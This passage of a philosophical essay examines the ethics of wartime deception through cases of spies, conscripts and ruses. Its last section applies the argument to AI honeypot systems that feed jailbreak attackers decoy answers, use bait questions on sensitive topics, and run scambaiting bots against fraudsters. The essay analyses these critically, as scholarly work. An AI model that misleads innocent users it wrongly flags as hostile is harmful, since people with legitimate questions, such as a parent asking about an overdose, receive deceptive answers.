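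This argument depends on the responsibility rule, because it assumes that Rebecca could become liable to serious harm without being at fault. Under a culpability rule she would keep all her rights, and Asset would need a lesser-evil justification for hurting her. The lie might still spare her an injury, but it would not prevent her from becoming liable to one.

Fabre agrees that the relatives are latent threats, that she had overlooked the complications this creates, and that Asset may deceive them intentionally. But she denies that his justification is paternalistic. She defines paternalism as acting for someone's good although that person refuses, or would refuse if she could. If Rebecca would justifiably refuse this kind of protection, Asset may not deceive her for her own good, though he may still deceive her for the sake of the mission. If she has reason to welcome the deception, he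 can presume her consent, so he is not being paternalistic.

Fabre adds that Rebecca may need protection from the commander too. If he learned that she had suspected Asset and said nothing, he might punish her as a traitor. And if she discovered the truth, she would have to choose between exposing a man who is trying to save lives and putting her own family at risk. Fabre thinks sparing her this choice is a reason for deceiving her, and even that Asset has a duty to deceive her.

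But Asset creates most of the danger from which he is protecting her. He is like a man who hides a bomb in a family's kitchen and tells them the box contains tax records to stop them opening it. The lie protects them, but they would have been safer if he had never come. The main justification for deceiving Rebecca must therefore be the lives that the mission will save. Her own interests add more to the justification if Green would otherwise have bombed the house.

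One of McMahan's cases suggests that it can be right to wrong an innocent person slightly even when a guilty person could be harmed instead. A woman can save herself from a highly culpable attacker either by killing him or by stopping him in a way that gives a bystander a painful bruise. McMahan thinks she should bruise the bystander. Death is far too great a harm to inflict on the attacker just to spare someone a bruise. Similarly, if Green could arrest the commander by fooling Rebecca for a weekend, doing so may be better than killing him, even though he is the one who has lost his rights.

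However, lying to someone for a weekend is very different from faking a friendship with them. Christie points out that if the relatives believe Asset, the commander is more likely to believe him too. This can be a fortunate side effect, as long as Asset has an independent reason to deceive them. But if he cultivates a relationship with Rebecca beyond what he needs to stop her from becoming a threat, he is using her as a means. In her book, Fabre ruled out intentionally deceiving local people who neither contribute to Blue's wrongs nor have a duty to help stop them. Christie finds this too strict, because using such people may also be the lesser evil if enough is at stake. Fabre now says that intentional deception can be justified, though it is harder to justify than unintended deception.

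Real infiltrators have gone much further than Asset. More than 150 British police officers infiltrated political groups over more than 40 years, and Hill and colleagues report that officers deceived women into sex and fathered children while undercover. Only an extraordinary threat could make that the lesser evil.

### The blameless conscript

Even if the culpability rule is right and the deceived conscript has lost none of his rights, deceiving him is easier to justify than deceiving Rebecca, because he is already driving a tank towards people who have done nothing wrong.

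The lesser-evil justification is straightforward if the false report only halts the column. In the figures above, the defenders impose a harm of 1 to prevent a harm of 100. This meets both the wide and the narrow test, so it makes little practical difference whether the conscript is slightly liable or not liable at all. The disagreement matters for more dangerous ruses. On the road with a 5 per cent risk of death, the harm to him is 6, which is within his limit if he is slightly liable. If he is not liable, the defenders have to show that 6 is substantially less than the harm they will prevent. That is easy if they will certainly save a life, but much harder if the ruse has only a one in ten chance of working.

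The defenders also have to consider the people who hear the report by accident. When the propagandist puts it on the morning news, a pregnant woman might turn back from a bridge that was her quickest way to the hospital. If the defenders can foresee this, they should probably claim instead that the mines are on a bridge that only the army uses.

The ruse may also be better for the conscript than having the defenders fire at his tank. This argument is stronger for him than for Rebecca, because the defenders did not bring the danger to him. The ruse also makes him less likely to kill someone for a story he will later find out was false. Fabre and Christie both count keeping a person out of wrongdoing as a benefit to that person, and he may well agree when he learns the truth.

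He would not agree that night, because he thinks people are being massacred across the river and more will die with every hour's delay. The defenders can presume his consent only by asking what he would want if he knew the facts. Fabre and Christie reason the same way when they imagine what Rebecca would think if Asset told her about his mission. This is a risky way to justify a lie, because the propagandist could also tell himself that his listeners would thank him if they understood the nation's need for minerals.

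Presumed consent is much more convincing for the coerced conscript. He already believes the war is wrong, and would probably be glad to hear that the bridge was mined. Because the report fools his officers too, they order a halt and have no reason to shoot him for disobedience. An honest leaflet urging him to desert would respect his judgement more, but it could easily get him killed.

None of this helps the defenders if the false report leads to an ambush. They cannot claim to be sparing the conscript a worse fate, and he would hardly consent to being ambushed. They need a lesser-evil justification for his death as well as for the lie.

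What they owe him afterwards depends on how the lie harmed him. If he lost a night, an explanation and an apology are probably enough. If he lost a leg on the detour, he has a claim to compensation, though his own state may owe him more, since it lied to him first and sent him to the river. If he died, nobody can make amends to him, but the defenders can still notify his family of his death. Fabre discusses Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers and notify their relatives. She objects to posting the pictures online, because this turns the news into psychological warfare, and suggests using the Red Cross's tracing service instead.

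## Choosing a rule when culpability cannot be seen

The defenders can explain themselves after the war partly because they may know by then who was in the column. When the radio operator sends the false report, he knows almost nothing about the people who will hear it. He needs a rule he can follow with so little knowledge, and that rule may not match the true account of who has lost which rights.

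### What a uniform shows

The operator can see only uniforms from across the river, so he can tell who belongs to the invading army but not who is to blame for the invasion.

In *Laws of War*, McMahan argues that a uniform does not even show that its wearer has agreed to be attacked. He imagines a young Pole who enlists when the Nazis invade. The Pole knows that his uniform makes him a target, but he wears it to uphold the convention that soldiers attack only soldiers, and so to draw fire away from civilians, much as a parent might distract a predator from her child. If wearing it meant consenting, a patriot who refused on principle to consent to a Nazi attack would have to fight out of uniform, which the law forbids.

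An army may still know something about its enemies as a group. In McMahan's example, about 95 per cent of the soldiers in an army are liable, and the other side may be permitted to kill a soldier from that army without knowing anything else about him. This permission is *evidence-relative*, meaning it depends on what the attackers have good reason to believe. The soldier they kill may in fact be among the 5 per cent who are not liable.

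General knowledge of this kind supports a responsibility rule much better than a culpability rule. McMahan's standard of responsibility is low, and the operator can see most of what it requires, since these people have driven tanks into another country. If he tried to estimate how many of them are to blame, he could easily be wrong about half the column, because he would need to know what news reached them, whether they questioned it and what their army does to people who refuse.

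### Ruses that reach everyone

Suppose a defector gives the operator a complete file on every soldier in the column. The operator now knows whom to blame, but he still has only one frequency, so the officer and the saboteur will hear the same words. Inflatable tanks are no more selective, because they fool anyone who sees them from far enough away.

McMahan separates these two obstacles with three cases about killing. In the first, the obstacle is physical, because a pilot sees 99 unjust combatants and a civilian standing close together and has only a large bomb. In the second, the combatants have also put a uniform on the civilian, so the pilot cannot tell which person he is. In the third, the obstacle is ignorance, because a helicopter crew with a gun shoots all 100 people one by one, knowing that one of them is a civilian in disguise but not which one. McMahan thinks that none of these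 attackers necessarily violates the constraint against intentionally killing the innocent, because the civilian's presence does nothing to help them.

A private message to an unknown soldier is like a bullet from the helicopter. A broadcast is like the bomb, except that the pilot would be just as successful if the civilian were somewhere else, whereas the false report may work only if the blameless soldiers believe it too. A conscript who knew that the bridge was clear would probably tell his officer, so the operator has a reason to want him deceived, as Asset did with the commander's relatives.

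Planners can narrow the audience somewhat. Skerker points out that civilians are unlikely to pick up and act on false signals sent over military frequencies. But a military frequency selects people by membership in the armed forces, so the signals miss the pregnant woman on her way to hospital and still reach the saboteur. Even Operation Mincemeat, which was aimed at a few intelligence officers, misled soldiers who had never seen the letters.

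The spread of a false story is also harder to predict than the spread of a bomb's debris. Skerker's example is *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, which the tsarist secret police forged in 1903 and which neo-Nazis and jihadists still cite. A false report about a bridge will be useless within days, which is a good reason to prefer it to a false story about the enemy's religion. Muhammad arranges methods of deception on a "ladder of escalation", adapted from Ross Bellaby, partly to deal with ruses that affect civilians. A planner could use such a ladder to choose a milder method, but not to work out which soldiers were to blame.

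### Why the law treats both sides alike

McMahan thinks writers on war have repeatedly confused its morality with its law. People design laws to serve a purpose, but morality, in his view, is mostly something they discover, and "it is what it is, whether it 'works' for us or not". A law can therefore be good even if it permits some morally wrong acts, and he thinks the law governing combat must at present permit some.

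His main reason is that most soldiers believe their war is just, and soldiers in unjust wars believe it almost as often as soldiers in just ones. Most who suspect otherwise would rather insist their side is right than admit it is wrong and have to decide whether to fight. No court or other authority corrects them in time. If the law gave a permission only to the just side, both sides would use it.

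If the law reserved decoys for armies with a just cause, invaders would claim to be stopping a massacre and keep using them. The law would restrain only an army that admitted to being in the wrong, and such an army would probably have stopped fighting already. Article 37(2) of Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*) therefore allows both sides to use ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, whatever their cause.

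A law that treats both sides equally could instead forbid all ruses. McMahan says the law must let combatants with a just cause kill, because they cannot fight without killing. They could perhaps fight without decoys, but they would have to rely more on missiles, so the ban would probably cause more deaths on both sides.

People can also apply the legal distinction between ruses and perfidy without knowing whether an enemy is to blame for the war, because it depends on whether the deception exploits his trust in a legal protection. The Lieber Institute's *The Tin Can Ruse* (2026) illustrates the distinction with a perhaps apocryphal story from the First World War, in which Allied soldiers threw tins of meat into the German trenches and the Germans picked them up and ate the meat. In the usual version, the Allied soldiers then threw grenades. The Germans had come to expect food out of habit,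 not because the law protected them.

McMahan similarly thinks that just combatants might occasionally be justified in attacking a civilian who bears heavy responsibility for an unjust war, but that it would be disastrous for the law to permit this. Unjust combatants would claim the permission, probably more often than just ones, and just combatants would be tempted to overuse it. A legal rule allowing armies to deceive blameworthy civilians would invite the same abuse, because the invaders could claim that every newspaper editor in the towns was to blame for something.

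McMahan argues that morality can support a law under which people will predictably violate each other's rights, because legally permitting a wrong is very different from committing one to prevent others. The lawmaker only creates conditions in which people will commit fewer serious wrongs. McMahan admits that more needs to be said. His argument is easier to accept for ruses than for killing, since a permitted ruse leaves the defender with only a false belief about some tanks, at least if nothing worse follows from it.

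McMahan wants the law to change eventually. He proposes an impartial international court that would judge whether wars are lawful, preferably while they are in progress or even before they begin. If soldiers could consult its rulings, the law might then treat the two sides differently. Fabre says much less about institutions, and her defence of espionage mostly leaves open whether the law should adopt her moral norms.

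Such a court would be of limited help to the defenders. It could tell them that the invasion was unjust, which they already believe, but not which soldiers in the column were to blame. Its ruling might increase the number who were, because a conscript who had heard about it and fought anyway would have a much weaker excuse. A deceived conscript would still have his excuse, because the state that controls his news would be unlikely to report the ruling.

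### Otsuka's question

McMahan therefore accepts equality in law but rejects it in morality. In *Licensed to Kill*, Otsuka (2011) asks whether McMahan can do both. If the law that lets both sides kill is morally justified, perhaps it gives them a moral right to kill.

Otsuka agrees with McMahan that a murderer may not shoot the police officer who is trying to stop him. But he argues that a just law permits soldiers on the unjust side to shoot, though it forbids the murderer to. His example is the ordinary German soldiers of the Second World War. Even if trying them had been practical and would have deterred future aggression, and the courts had reduced each sentence to fit the soldier's excuse, he thinks most people would have opposed punishing those who had kept to the rules of combat. The soldiers' excuses cannot fully explain this opposition, because people are willing to punish terrorists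 and war criminals whose excuses are just as good. He concludes that soldiers on both sides have a moral right to kill, in the sense that others have a duty not to punish them for it.

Otsuka is less sure whether just combatants also lose their right not to be killed. A fair institution sometimes overrides a right that a person still has. If a court follows proper procedures and convicts an innocent man, he has still suffered an injustice, which is why the state releases him when it learns the truth, clears his record and sometimes compensates him. Nobody thinks that a just combatant wounded in lawful combat has a similar claim against the man who shot him. Otsuka takes this as some evidence that the just combatant had no right against being shot.

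McMahan answers that soldiers on the unjust side should not be punished because they have broken no law, and that the law exempts them only for practical reasons, mainly the difficulty of telling the two sides apart. A legal permission based on such reasons cannot show that the act is morally permissible.

Otsuka concedes much of this. A German conscript who realised that his side was in the wrong would still have been immune from punishment if he fought on, but he ought to have deserted, sabotaged his own side or at least done as little harm as he could. If it would have been wrong for him to fight, it was also wrong for the men who fought beside him, whatever excuses they had.

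McMahan seems to have the stronger argument. The lack of compensation for wounded soldiers may itself have a practical explanation, since both sides would claim to be the innocent party after most wars. In the river example, Otsuka's argument shows that nobody should prosecute the invaders for their inflatable tanks, but the defender may still have a complaint about them.

### An illustration with 100 soldiers

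If the uniform does not determine what the defenders may do, they can ask whether a ruse is the lesser evil, given a rough idea of who will hear it. The figures in this illustration are invented, and their scale differs from the one used earlier for the conscript.

Suppose a ruse reaches 100 soldiers, of whom 20 are culpable, and prevents harm of 250 to people in the towns. Under a culpability rule, deceiving the 20 culpable soldiers wrongs nobody, while deceiving each of the 80 blameless soldiers counts as a wrong of 1. If the ruse leads all 100 soldiers to their deaths, the death of each blameless soldier counts as 50.

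| What the ruse does | Wrong to the 80 blameless soldiers | Harm prevented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts them for the night | 80 × 1 = 80 | 250 | Passes |
| Leads them all to their deaths | 80 × 50 = 4,000 | 250 | Fails |

The defenders need to know only roughly how many soldiers are culpable, not which 20. Even if all 100 were blameless, the wrong of halting them would be 100, and the ruse would still be permitted. Ignorance about blame therefore hardly matters for harmless ruses, though it matters a great deal for ambushes.

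The choice between culpability and responsibility also affects the result. If 95 of the 100 soldiers are responsible for the threat and responsibility is enough for liability, only five of the deaths wrong someone who is not liable. Those deaths count for 5 × 50 = 250, instead of the 4,000 counted when liability requires culpability. An ambush that prevented harm of 1,000 would pass if responsibility is enough, but would fall far short if culpability is required. The 95 might still have a complaint, because liability comes in degrees and some of them may not be liable to be killed.

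The most important thing the sum leaves out is the extra weight that many people give to rights. In *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, Underwood (2019) says that intentionally killing people who are not liable is permissible only if it is a *substantially* lesser evil. Lazar observes in *A Reply to McMahan* that McMahan for a long time allowed such killing only to avert a catastrophe worse than anything a justified war typically aims to prevent. If every wrong is multiplied by four to reflect this weight, the wrong of halting the soldiers rises from 80 to 320, and even the harmless ruse is ruled out. That seems too strict for a night's delay, so the extra weight should perhaps depend on how serious the violation is.

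Shlomo Cohen, by contrast, argues in *Are There Moral Limits to Military Deception?* that truthfulness places no limits of its own on military deception, and that the only limit is the principle of not harming people who do not intend to harm us. On this view the false belief would count as 0, not 1. Cohen's test is easier to apply than a test of blame, because a soldier's actions, such as aiming a tank gun at a town, usually show whether he intends harm. But it seems to leave the deceived conscript with no protection even against the ambush, because he does intend to harm the defenders.

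The total also does not show who bears the harm. Underwood describes a defender who can save someone from two hitmen in either of two ways. Releasing a boulder would kill the hitmen and break the victim's toe, while throwing a grenade would only stun the hitmen but badly wound a bystander. The grenade does less harm overall, but he thinks it would be intolerable to make the bystander suffer for the hitmen's benefit. Similarly, a ruse that spared the column by sending it through a village could do less harm in total and still be the wrong choice.

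It is also not obvious that small wrongs add up in this simple way. McMahan thinks it would be proportionate to kill 1,000 fully culpable attackers, one after another, if each would otherwise kill you, but that it might not be if they were only minimally responsible. He tentatively suggests that killing a minimally responsible person leaves a moral "remainder", because it would have been fairer to share the harm with that person had that been possible, and that enough remainders may outweigh the defender's claim to live. It is much less clear whether the same is true of 1,000 people who each lose an evening to a false report.

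Finally, the ruse may not work. If its chance of success is one in three, the expected harm prevented falls to about 83, barely more than the wrong of 80. The calculation also leaves out necessity, so even if the ambush prevented harm of 10,000, it could be wrong if it was unnecessary.

Underwood, a US Army officer who fought in Baghdad in 2005, thinks that soldiers who are uncertain should choose the option most likely to put the burdens of a war on the people most responsible for it. He also discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit that bears on the defenders' choice. Rising water has trapped 100 miners in one of two shafts, and the rescuers do not know which. Closing one gate saves all 100 if they are in shaft A and nobody if they are in shaft B, and closing a second gate does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves 90 either way. The rescuers should close the third gate, although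 they know that closing one of the others would be better.

Like the third gate, the false report is unlikely to be a disaster however many of the soldiers are culpable, though it may not be the best choice. If every soldier in the column were a willing murderer, an ambush might protect the towns more reliably, and if every soldier were an honest dupe, the defenders might do better to broadcast the truth.

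### When the defenders can see more

The case for treating everyone in the column alike weakens when the defenders deal with one person whom they know. Suppose the officer comes to the riverbank to talk under a white flag. The defenders' envoy knows who he is and nobody else is listening, so both obstacles are gone. The envoy may not use the talks as a trap, because the Protocol lists feigning an intent to negotiate under a flag of truce as an example of perfidy. But if the talks are genuine and the envoy exaggerates the number of missiles on his side, the officer has little ground for complaint. If a lieutenant comes instead, hoping to surrender his platoon, the same lie might frighten him into returning to the war. A status rule would treat the two men alike, although the envoy can easily tell them apart.

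An interrogator has even more opportunity to learn about the person in front of her, because she has days with a single prisoner and can ask him why he fought. If he turns out to be the saboteur, falsely telling him that his friends have confessed would wrong someone who risked his life to stop the invasion. Her ignorance may excuse the lie in the first hour, but it becomes a weaker excuse the longer she goes without asking.

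Detailed records could give an army similar knowledge about many people at once. Skerker notes that armies have used leaflets and, more recently, text messages to encourage enemy soldiers to surrender. A text message can go to a single phone, so if the defenders had the column's personnel files and intercepted letters, they could send a false order to the officer and an honest offer of safe passage to the coerced conscript.

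Such records are much better evidence of what people did than of why they did it. A soldier who posts slogans in favour of the war may believe them or be afraid of his sergeant. The defenders would also be judging their own enemies in secret, with a strong motive to find them guilty. It therefore seems safer to use individual data to spare someone than to justify treating him worse.

None of this requires changing the law. The law permits ruses but does not require them, so an army that knows more can hold itself to a stricter standard. If that standard were a legal duty, the invaders would claim to have met it too.

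### Status as evidence of liability

Someone who attacks or deceives an enemy because of the enemy's uniform may think that membership of the enemy force itself removes the right not to be attacked or deceived, which makes membership the *ground* of liability. Or he may think that responsibility or blame removes that right, and treat the uniform as *evidence* that the enemy is responsible or to blame.

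McMahan says that liability depends on what a person does, not on membership in a group. In his view, anyone who derives liability from membership accepts the sort of liability by association that lets a terrorist think he may kill a person for being an Israeli Jew. But he allows soldiers to rely on uniforms as evidence. The helicopter crew who shoot the disguised civilian make a reasonable mistake about who he is, whereas a terrorist who kills an Israeli child knows that the victim is a child and wrongly thinks that a child could be liable.

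An invader's uniform is good evidence that he is responsible for an unjust threat but fairly poor evidence that he is to blame for it. The defender's uniform is evidence of neither, because his side poses no unjust threat. The deceived conscript will think it does, but his mistake does not take away any of the defender's rights.

McMahan once thought that a just combatant who reasonably but mistakenly attacked a harmless enemy soldier became liable to counterattack. He later rejected this view because the harmless soldier, like the practical joker, is responsible for looking dangerous. Such a soldier may also help his comrades by drawing fire away from them. The second point does not apply to the saboteur, who is doing the column far more harm than good.

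Suppose the saboteur signals to the defenders an hour before they send the false report. The signal would change nothing if his uniform were the ground of his liability. But if the uniform was only evidence of it, the defenders now have better evidence, and they should tell him the bridge is clear if they can do so without giving the ruse away.

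## AI systems built to deceive attackers

The defenders at the river can see a uniform, but a computer system that deceives attackers usually has only their messages as evidence, so its designers have to decide which messages should trigger the deception. Security engineers have long used *honeypots*, decoy computers that attract intruders so that defenders can study them or waste their time. Some newer honeypots use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to deceive people in conversation.

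### HoneyTrap

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects a chatbot from *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to make it produce something its safeguards forbid. A chatbot normally refuses requests it detects as harmful, but this system gives answers that seem to bring the user closer to his goal and contain nothing he can use.

Four AI agents divide the work. The Threat Interceptor stalls and replies vaguely. The Misdirection Controller writes the decoy answers, the Forensic Tracker records and analyses the user's behaviour, and the System Harmonizer adjusts the defence during the conversation.

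Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on 100 hostile and 100 harmless conversations of three to ten turns each. They used four models from 2023 and 2024 and compared HoneyTrap with four other defences.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded against the best rival defence | Attacks that succeeded against HoneyTrap | Attacks that HoneyTrap met with a misleading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11.4% | 6.4% | 53% |
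| GPT-4 | 11.8% | 5.7% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 22.2% | 14.0% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.4% | 9.4% | 67% |

Language models judged which answers were misleading, so the last column does not show how many human attackers would have believed those answers. It is also unclear how much a current model would gain from HoneyTrap. That matters for necessity, because there is less reason to mislead an attacker if the model can reliably refuse him.

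HoneyTrap starts deceiving a user when it estimates that his query is probably malicious. This trigger does not depend on the user's group membership or blame. A criminal, a teenager acting on a dare and a man being blackmailed would all get the same decoy if they typed the same words. Of the facts that might make deception permissible, the trigger most closely matches the user's apparent part in an attack.

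The estimated probability that a user is malicious can also be wrong. In one demonstration, it rises from 9 to 34 to 55 per cent as a user sends three messages about politicians and drug abuse. The third message only suggests learning from past leaders whose impairments affected major decisions. This user is hostile, but a history student could send the same message.

Even a fairly accurate system may mislead more innocent people than attackers, because attackers are rare. In an invented example, 100 out of 10,000 conversations are hostile, and the system correctly flags 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would then deceive 90 attackers and 198 innocent users.

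The test's harmless conversations do not show how often this would happen. Most were standard exercises in subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and the models' average helpfulness scores ranged from 7.1 to 8.4 with HoneyTrap running. This suggests that the system does not spoil ordinary use. But an average can stay high even if a few users get useless answers, and those most at risk are people with an innocent reason to ask something alarming.

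A refusal would also inconvenience the history student, but she would know she had been refused and could go to a library. If she gets a decoy, she may put it in her essay. Deceiving a real attacker is easy to justify, since the attacker loses only some time and the money spent on computing. The main moral objection to HoneyTrap is therefore that it will sometimes deceive the wrong person.

### The Active Honeypot Guardrail

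Wu, Wang and Liao's *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) proposes deceiving people earlier, while their intentions are still unclear. When a user raises a sensitive topic, a "bait" model adds a follow-up question meant to make a hostile user think he is making progress and say more about what he wants. A filter also removes usable dangerous details from the main answer, while leaving the impression that the chatbot has partly answered. The system then judges the user by how he responds to the bait.

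The 13 sensitive topics include violent crime and malware, but also self-harm, legal advice, political information and health, so at first little more than the subject of a conversation triggers the deception. The system uses the first decoy to find out whether it should be deceiving the person. Liability cannot justify that decoy, because nobody loses a right to honest dealing by asking about health.

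A mother might ask what dose of a painkiller is dangerous because her son has just swallowed some tablets. If the filter removes the dose and leaves an answer that seems complete, she may not realise that she needs to ask someone else. A plain refusal with the number of a poisons helpline would help her much more.

A follow-up question such as "What do you need this for?" can be honest, and the answer may still be revealing. The question becomes deceptive when its wording suggests that the system is willing to help when it is not. The deceptive version is necessary only if it exposes more attackers than the honest one. Wu and colleagues compared their system only with the built-in defences of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and not with a system that asks honest questions.

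Bait may also lead a curious user to request something he otherwise wouldn't have. That resembles police entrapment, and it makes the evidence less reliable because his next message partly reflects the bait's encouragement.

The system stopped 98.05 per cent of the attacks in the test, compared with 19.96 per cent for GPT-4o's own defences. But the test data contained no safe requests, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so the result does not show how the system treats legitimate users. Their measure is the share of all messages that a system handles correctly, by blocking attacks and letting harmless requests through, so a system that blocked every message in this test would have scored 100 per cent.

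The best defence of such a system is probably that it is the lesser evil. Slightly misleading many innocent people might be worth it if that reliably exposed someone trying to build a weapon that could kill thousands. No comparable danger seems to justify misleading people who ask for legal advice.

### AI scambaiters

*Scambaiting* means posing as a potential victim to waste a fraudster's time or get information out of him. Hobbyists have done it by hand for years, but a language model can carry on hundreds of conversations at once.

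*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluates a system that a company ran for just over five months. A ChatGPT-based model wrote emails to scammers under ten false identities, and a human operator reviewed each email before it went out. The main aim was to learn about *mule accounts*, the bank accounts through which criminals receive and pass on stolen money, so that banks could shut them down.

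The system wrote to 2,638 addresses and received replies from 1,285 of them (48.7 per cent). In 466 cases, about 18 per cent of the total, the scammer revealed account details. The paper's headline figure is a disclosure rate of about 32 per cent among scammers who replied, although 466 out of 1,285 is 36 per cent. Half of the disclosures came within 3.3 days, but the exchange with the most messages had 206 over 56 days.

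Researchers use a second system, CHATTERBOX, to investigate slower scams, in which the fraudster spends weeks building a friendship or romance before mentioning an investment. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) ran it for seven weeks with 37 invented victims, for whom they had synthetic selfies. It conversed with 568 scammer accounts. The conversations they analysed averaged 44 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest had 487 messages. The language model cost about $2 a day when the system was busiest.

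The evidence of an attack is stronger for both systems than for HoneyTrap. The company took its addresses from spam traps and other scambaiting platforms. CHATTERBOX never makes the first contact and stops if the other person stops, and a human had to approve its first ten interactions with each account. If a conversation did not clearly look like a scam, the researchers ended it. These are good safeguards against deceiving someone who typed a wrong number, but they do not show why the person is sending the messages.

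Spokoyny and colleagues acknowledge that the people who run these scams are often victims themselves, and that much of the workforce is forced labour. But in their ethics section they write that it is the scammers' "own agency that brings them to us". They argue that the public interest outweighs the deception, and that the scammers should suffer no tangible injury because the researchers do not try to identify them. The section does not discuss what might happen to a worker who spends a week on a target who never pays.

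### Forced labour in scam compounds

Many scam messages come from guarded compounds in South-East Asia. The UN Human Rights Office's *A Wicked Problem* (2026) cites estimates of at least 300,000 scam workers from 66 countries. In July 2026 the UN's migration agency gave a similar figure for Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, and said traffickers had brought in people from more than 80 countries, according to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026).

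The UN bodies disagree about how many of these workers are trafficking victims. The migration agency says tens of thousands, while the Human Rights Office's press release, *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres* (2026), gives a figure of hundreds of thousands. The number is hard to establish partly because the authorities often fail to screen people properly when they leave a compound.

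Recruiters typically advertise well-paid office jobs to people who speak good English. On arrival, the workers lose their passports and often their phones, and guards stop them from leaving. Some knew they would be committing fraud, but most of those did not know the operators would lock them in and use severe violence against them.

The Human Rights Office interviewed 19 survivors and drew on the testimony of dozens more. A Sri Lankan man said guards punished people who missed their monthly targets by holding them for hours in containers of water, known as "water prisons". Survivors described morning assemblies at which guards tortured low-performing teams in front of the others. A Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to a harsher compound. Other operators withheld food. A Bangladeshi man said operators had ordered him to beat fellow workers.

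Time matters a great deal to a trafficked scam worker. Kinetz (2026), in *Four days to make victims fall in love*, reports that traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he had four days to make each target fall in love with him. An average CHATTERBOX conversation lasted almost twice that long, but he had many targets at once, so a bot would have taken up only part of his time.

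### The three rules and the trafficked worker

Suppose a man answered an advertisement for an office job and now sends messages under guard. For the past week he has been courting a language model posing as a retired teacher.

The status rule does not fit him well. He works for the gang, but he is no more a member of it than a kidnapped cook is of a pirate crew. Even if doing the gang's work counts as membership, he did not volunteer for it, and he has not accepted a practice in which each side expects the other's tricks. A rule based only on his role in the attack would permit the deception, because he sends the messages.

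The responsibility rule probably permits some deception of a man forced to send scam messages. He knows that his messages cheat people, and McMahan thinks that duress reduces responsibility without usually removing all of it. But the man threatens people's savings rather than their lives, so he is liable to much less than a coerced conscript is.

The formula from the conscript's case can illustrate this, again with invented figures. If a death counts as 100 and the loss of someone's savings as 20, a worker with a 0.1 share of responsibility for that loss is liable to harm of up to 0.1 × 20 = 2. Believing in the teacher for a week might do him a harm of 1, which is within his limit. If the wasted week also adds a 10 per cent risk of a beating, and a beating counts as 30, the total is 1 + 3 = 4, which exceeds his limit.

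He might not be liable even to that first 1. On McMahan's definition, a person is liable only if he acts without objective justification, and cheating a stranger out of $50 to avoid torture may be justified as the lesser evil. This argument is much weaker if he takes a widow's life savings, and weaker still if he does the same to twenty others.

Under a culpability rule, a man trafficked into working as an online scammer is not liable to any defensive harm if duress fully excuses him. His excuse is very strong, because to save himself he only has to help steal from people, whereas a coerced conscript has to help kill them. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said of people in his position, "They are victims. They are not criminals", according to Scoop's *Hundreds Of Thousands Trafficked To Work As Online Scammers In SE Asia*. South-East Asian states have also adopted a *non-punishment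 principle*, which protects trafficked people from prosecution for crimes they committed as a direct result of being trafficked. Strictly, though, that principle concerns punishment, not liability to defensive harm.

The scambaiter does not know whether it is talking to this man, to a willing fraudster or to the manager who beats them both. It may not be talking to a person at all. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) studies scams in which AI agents write the messages on both sides. If no worker is held responsible for a particular conversation, this problem largely disappears.

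### Blocking, wasting time and finding the compound

If the worker is not liable, the deception is permissible only if it is the lesser evil, which depends largely on how much harm it prevents. Scams caused losses of $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025, according to a UN estimate in Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026). Dividing that by 300,000 workers gives about $800 to $1,000 per worker per day. This is very rough, because the two estimates come from different sources and not every worker sends messages. But it suggests that a bot that takes up a twentieth of a worker's day prevents perhaps $40 to $50 of losses.

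*Blocking* the scammer's messages, for instance with a spam filter, involves no deception and fully protects anyone who would have received them. It may also make him miss his target, but nobody owes him their savings, and he can spend the time on something else. Unfortunately, he usually spends it pursuing another potential victim. Siadati and colleagues compare blocking to whack-a-mole, because scammers quickly find ways around it.

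Wasting the worker's time protects that other victim only by keeping the worker from someone who might have paid. This also puts the worker in danger, so a designer cannot easily keep the benefit to the public while removing the danger to him. The defenders at the river could do the equivalent by choosing a bridge that only the army used.

Time-wasting would be easier to justify if it put the compounds out of business. Satyam and colleagues find that scams stop being profitable in their model once bots make up a large enough share of the people scammers talk to. A much simpler calculation shows the idea. Let *g* be the average profit from a conversation with a real person, *c* the average loss from a conversation with a bot, and *p* the share of conversations that are with bots. The average profit per conversation is then

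(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *c*,

which falls to zero when *p* = *g* / (*g* + *c*). If *g* is $30 and *c* is $20, the scammers break even when 60 per cent of their conversations are with bots. At 20 per cent, they still make 0.8 × $30 − 0.2 × $20 = $20 per conversation, a third less than they would without any bots. The compound stays open, but its workers bring in less, and some of them will miss their targets. A small scambaiting campaign could therefore do the workers more harm, relative to the good it achieves, than a very large one.

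It is fair to object that the guards, not the scambaiters, are responsible for the beatings, and that gangs could protect their business by being crueller if a threat to beat the workers made it wrong to resist the fraud. So a pensioner who keeps a scammer talking for an afternoon has done nothing wrong. But people who plan a deception still have to count the harm they expect others to do because of it, even if they give it less weight. An organisation that runs thousands of bots can also choose among several ways of fighting fraud, so it needs a reason for choosing one that may get people beaten.

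Asking for account details is a better use of the same deception. The bot can stop as soon as it has them, and closing a mule account protects everyone who would have paid into it. It also puts more of the burden on the operators, who have to replace the account. But this method can also harm people. OHCHR found that some operators had forced trafficked workers to open accounts or hand over their own. A Thai woman who had been a "money mule" faced criminal charges after her rescue, and others risked losing access to banking permanently. Banks and police would need to treat an account holder as a possible victim.

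The worker has the most to gain from *Deceiving the worker to locate the compound*. Martin (2026) reports in *West African scam compounds raided, more than 100 suspected trafficking victims ‘rescued’* that police in Ghana raided a compound outside Accra in October 2026, arrested 19 people and identified 117 others as trafficking victims. If the false teacher's questions led to a rescue like that, the worker would probably be glad that she had fooled him, so it seems reasonable to presume his consent, as with the coerced conscript.

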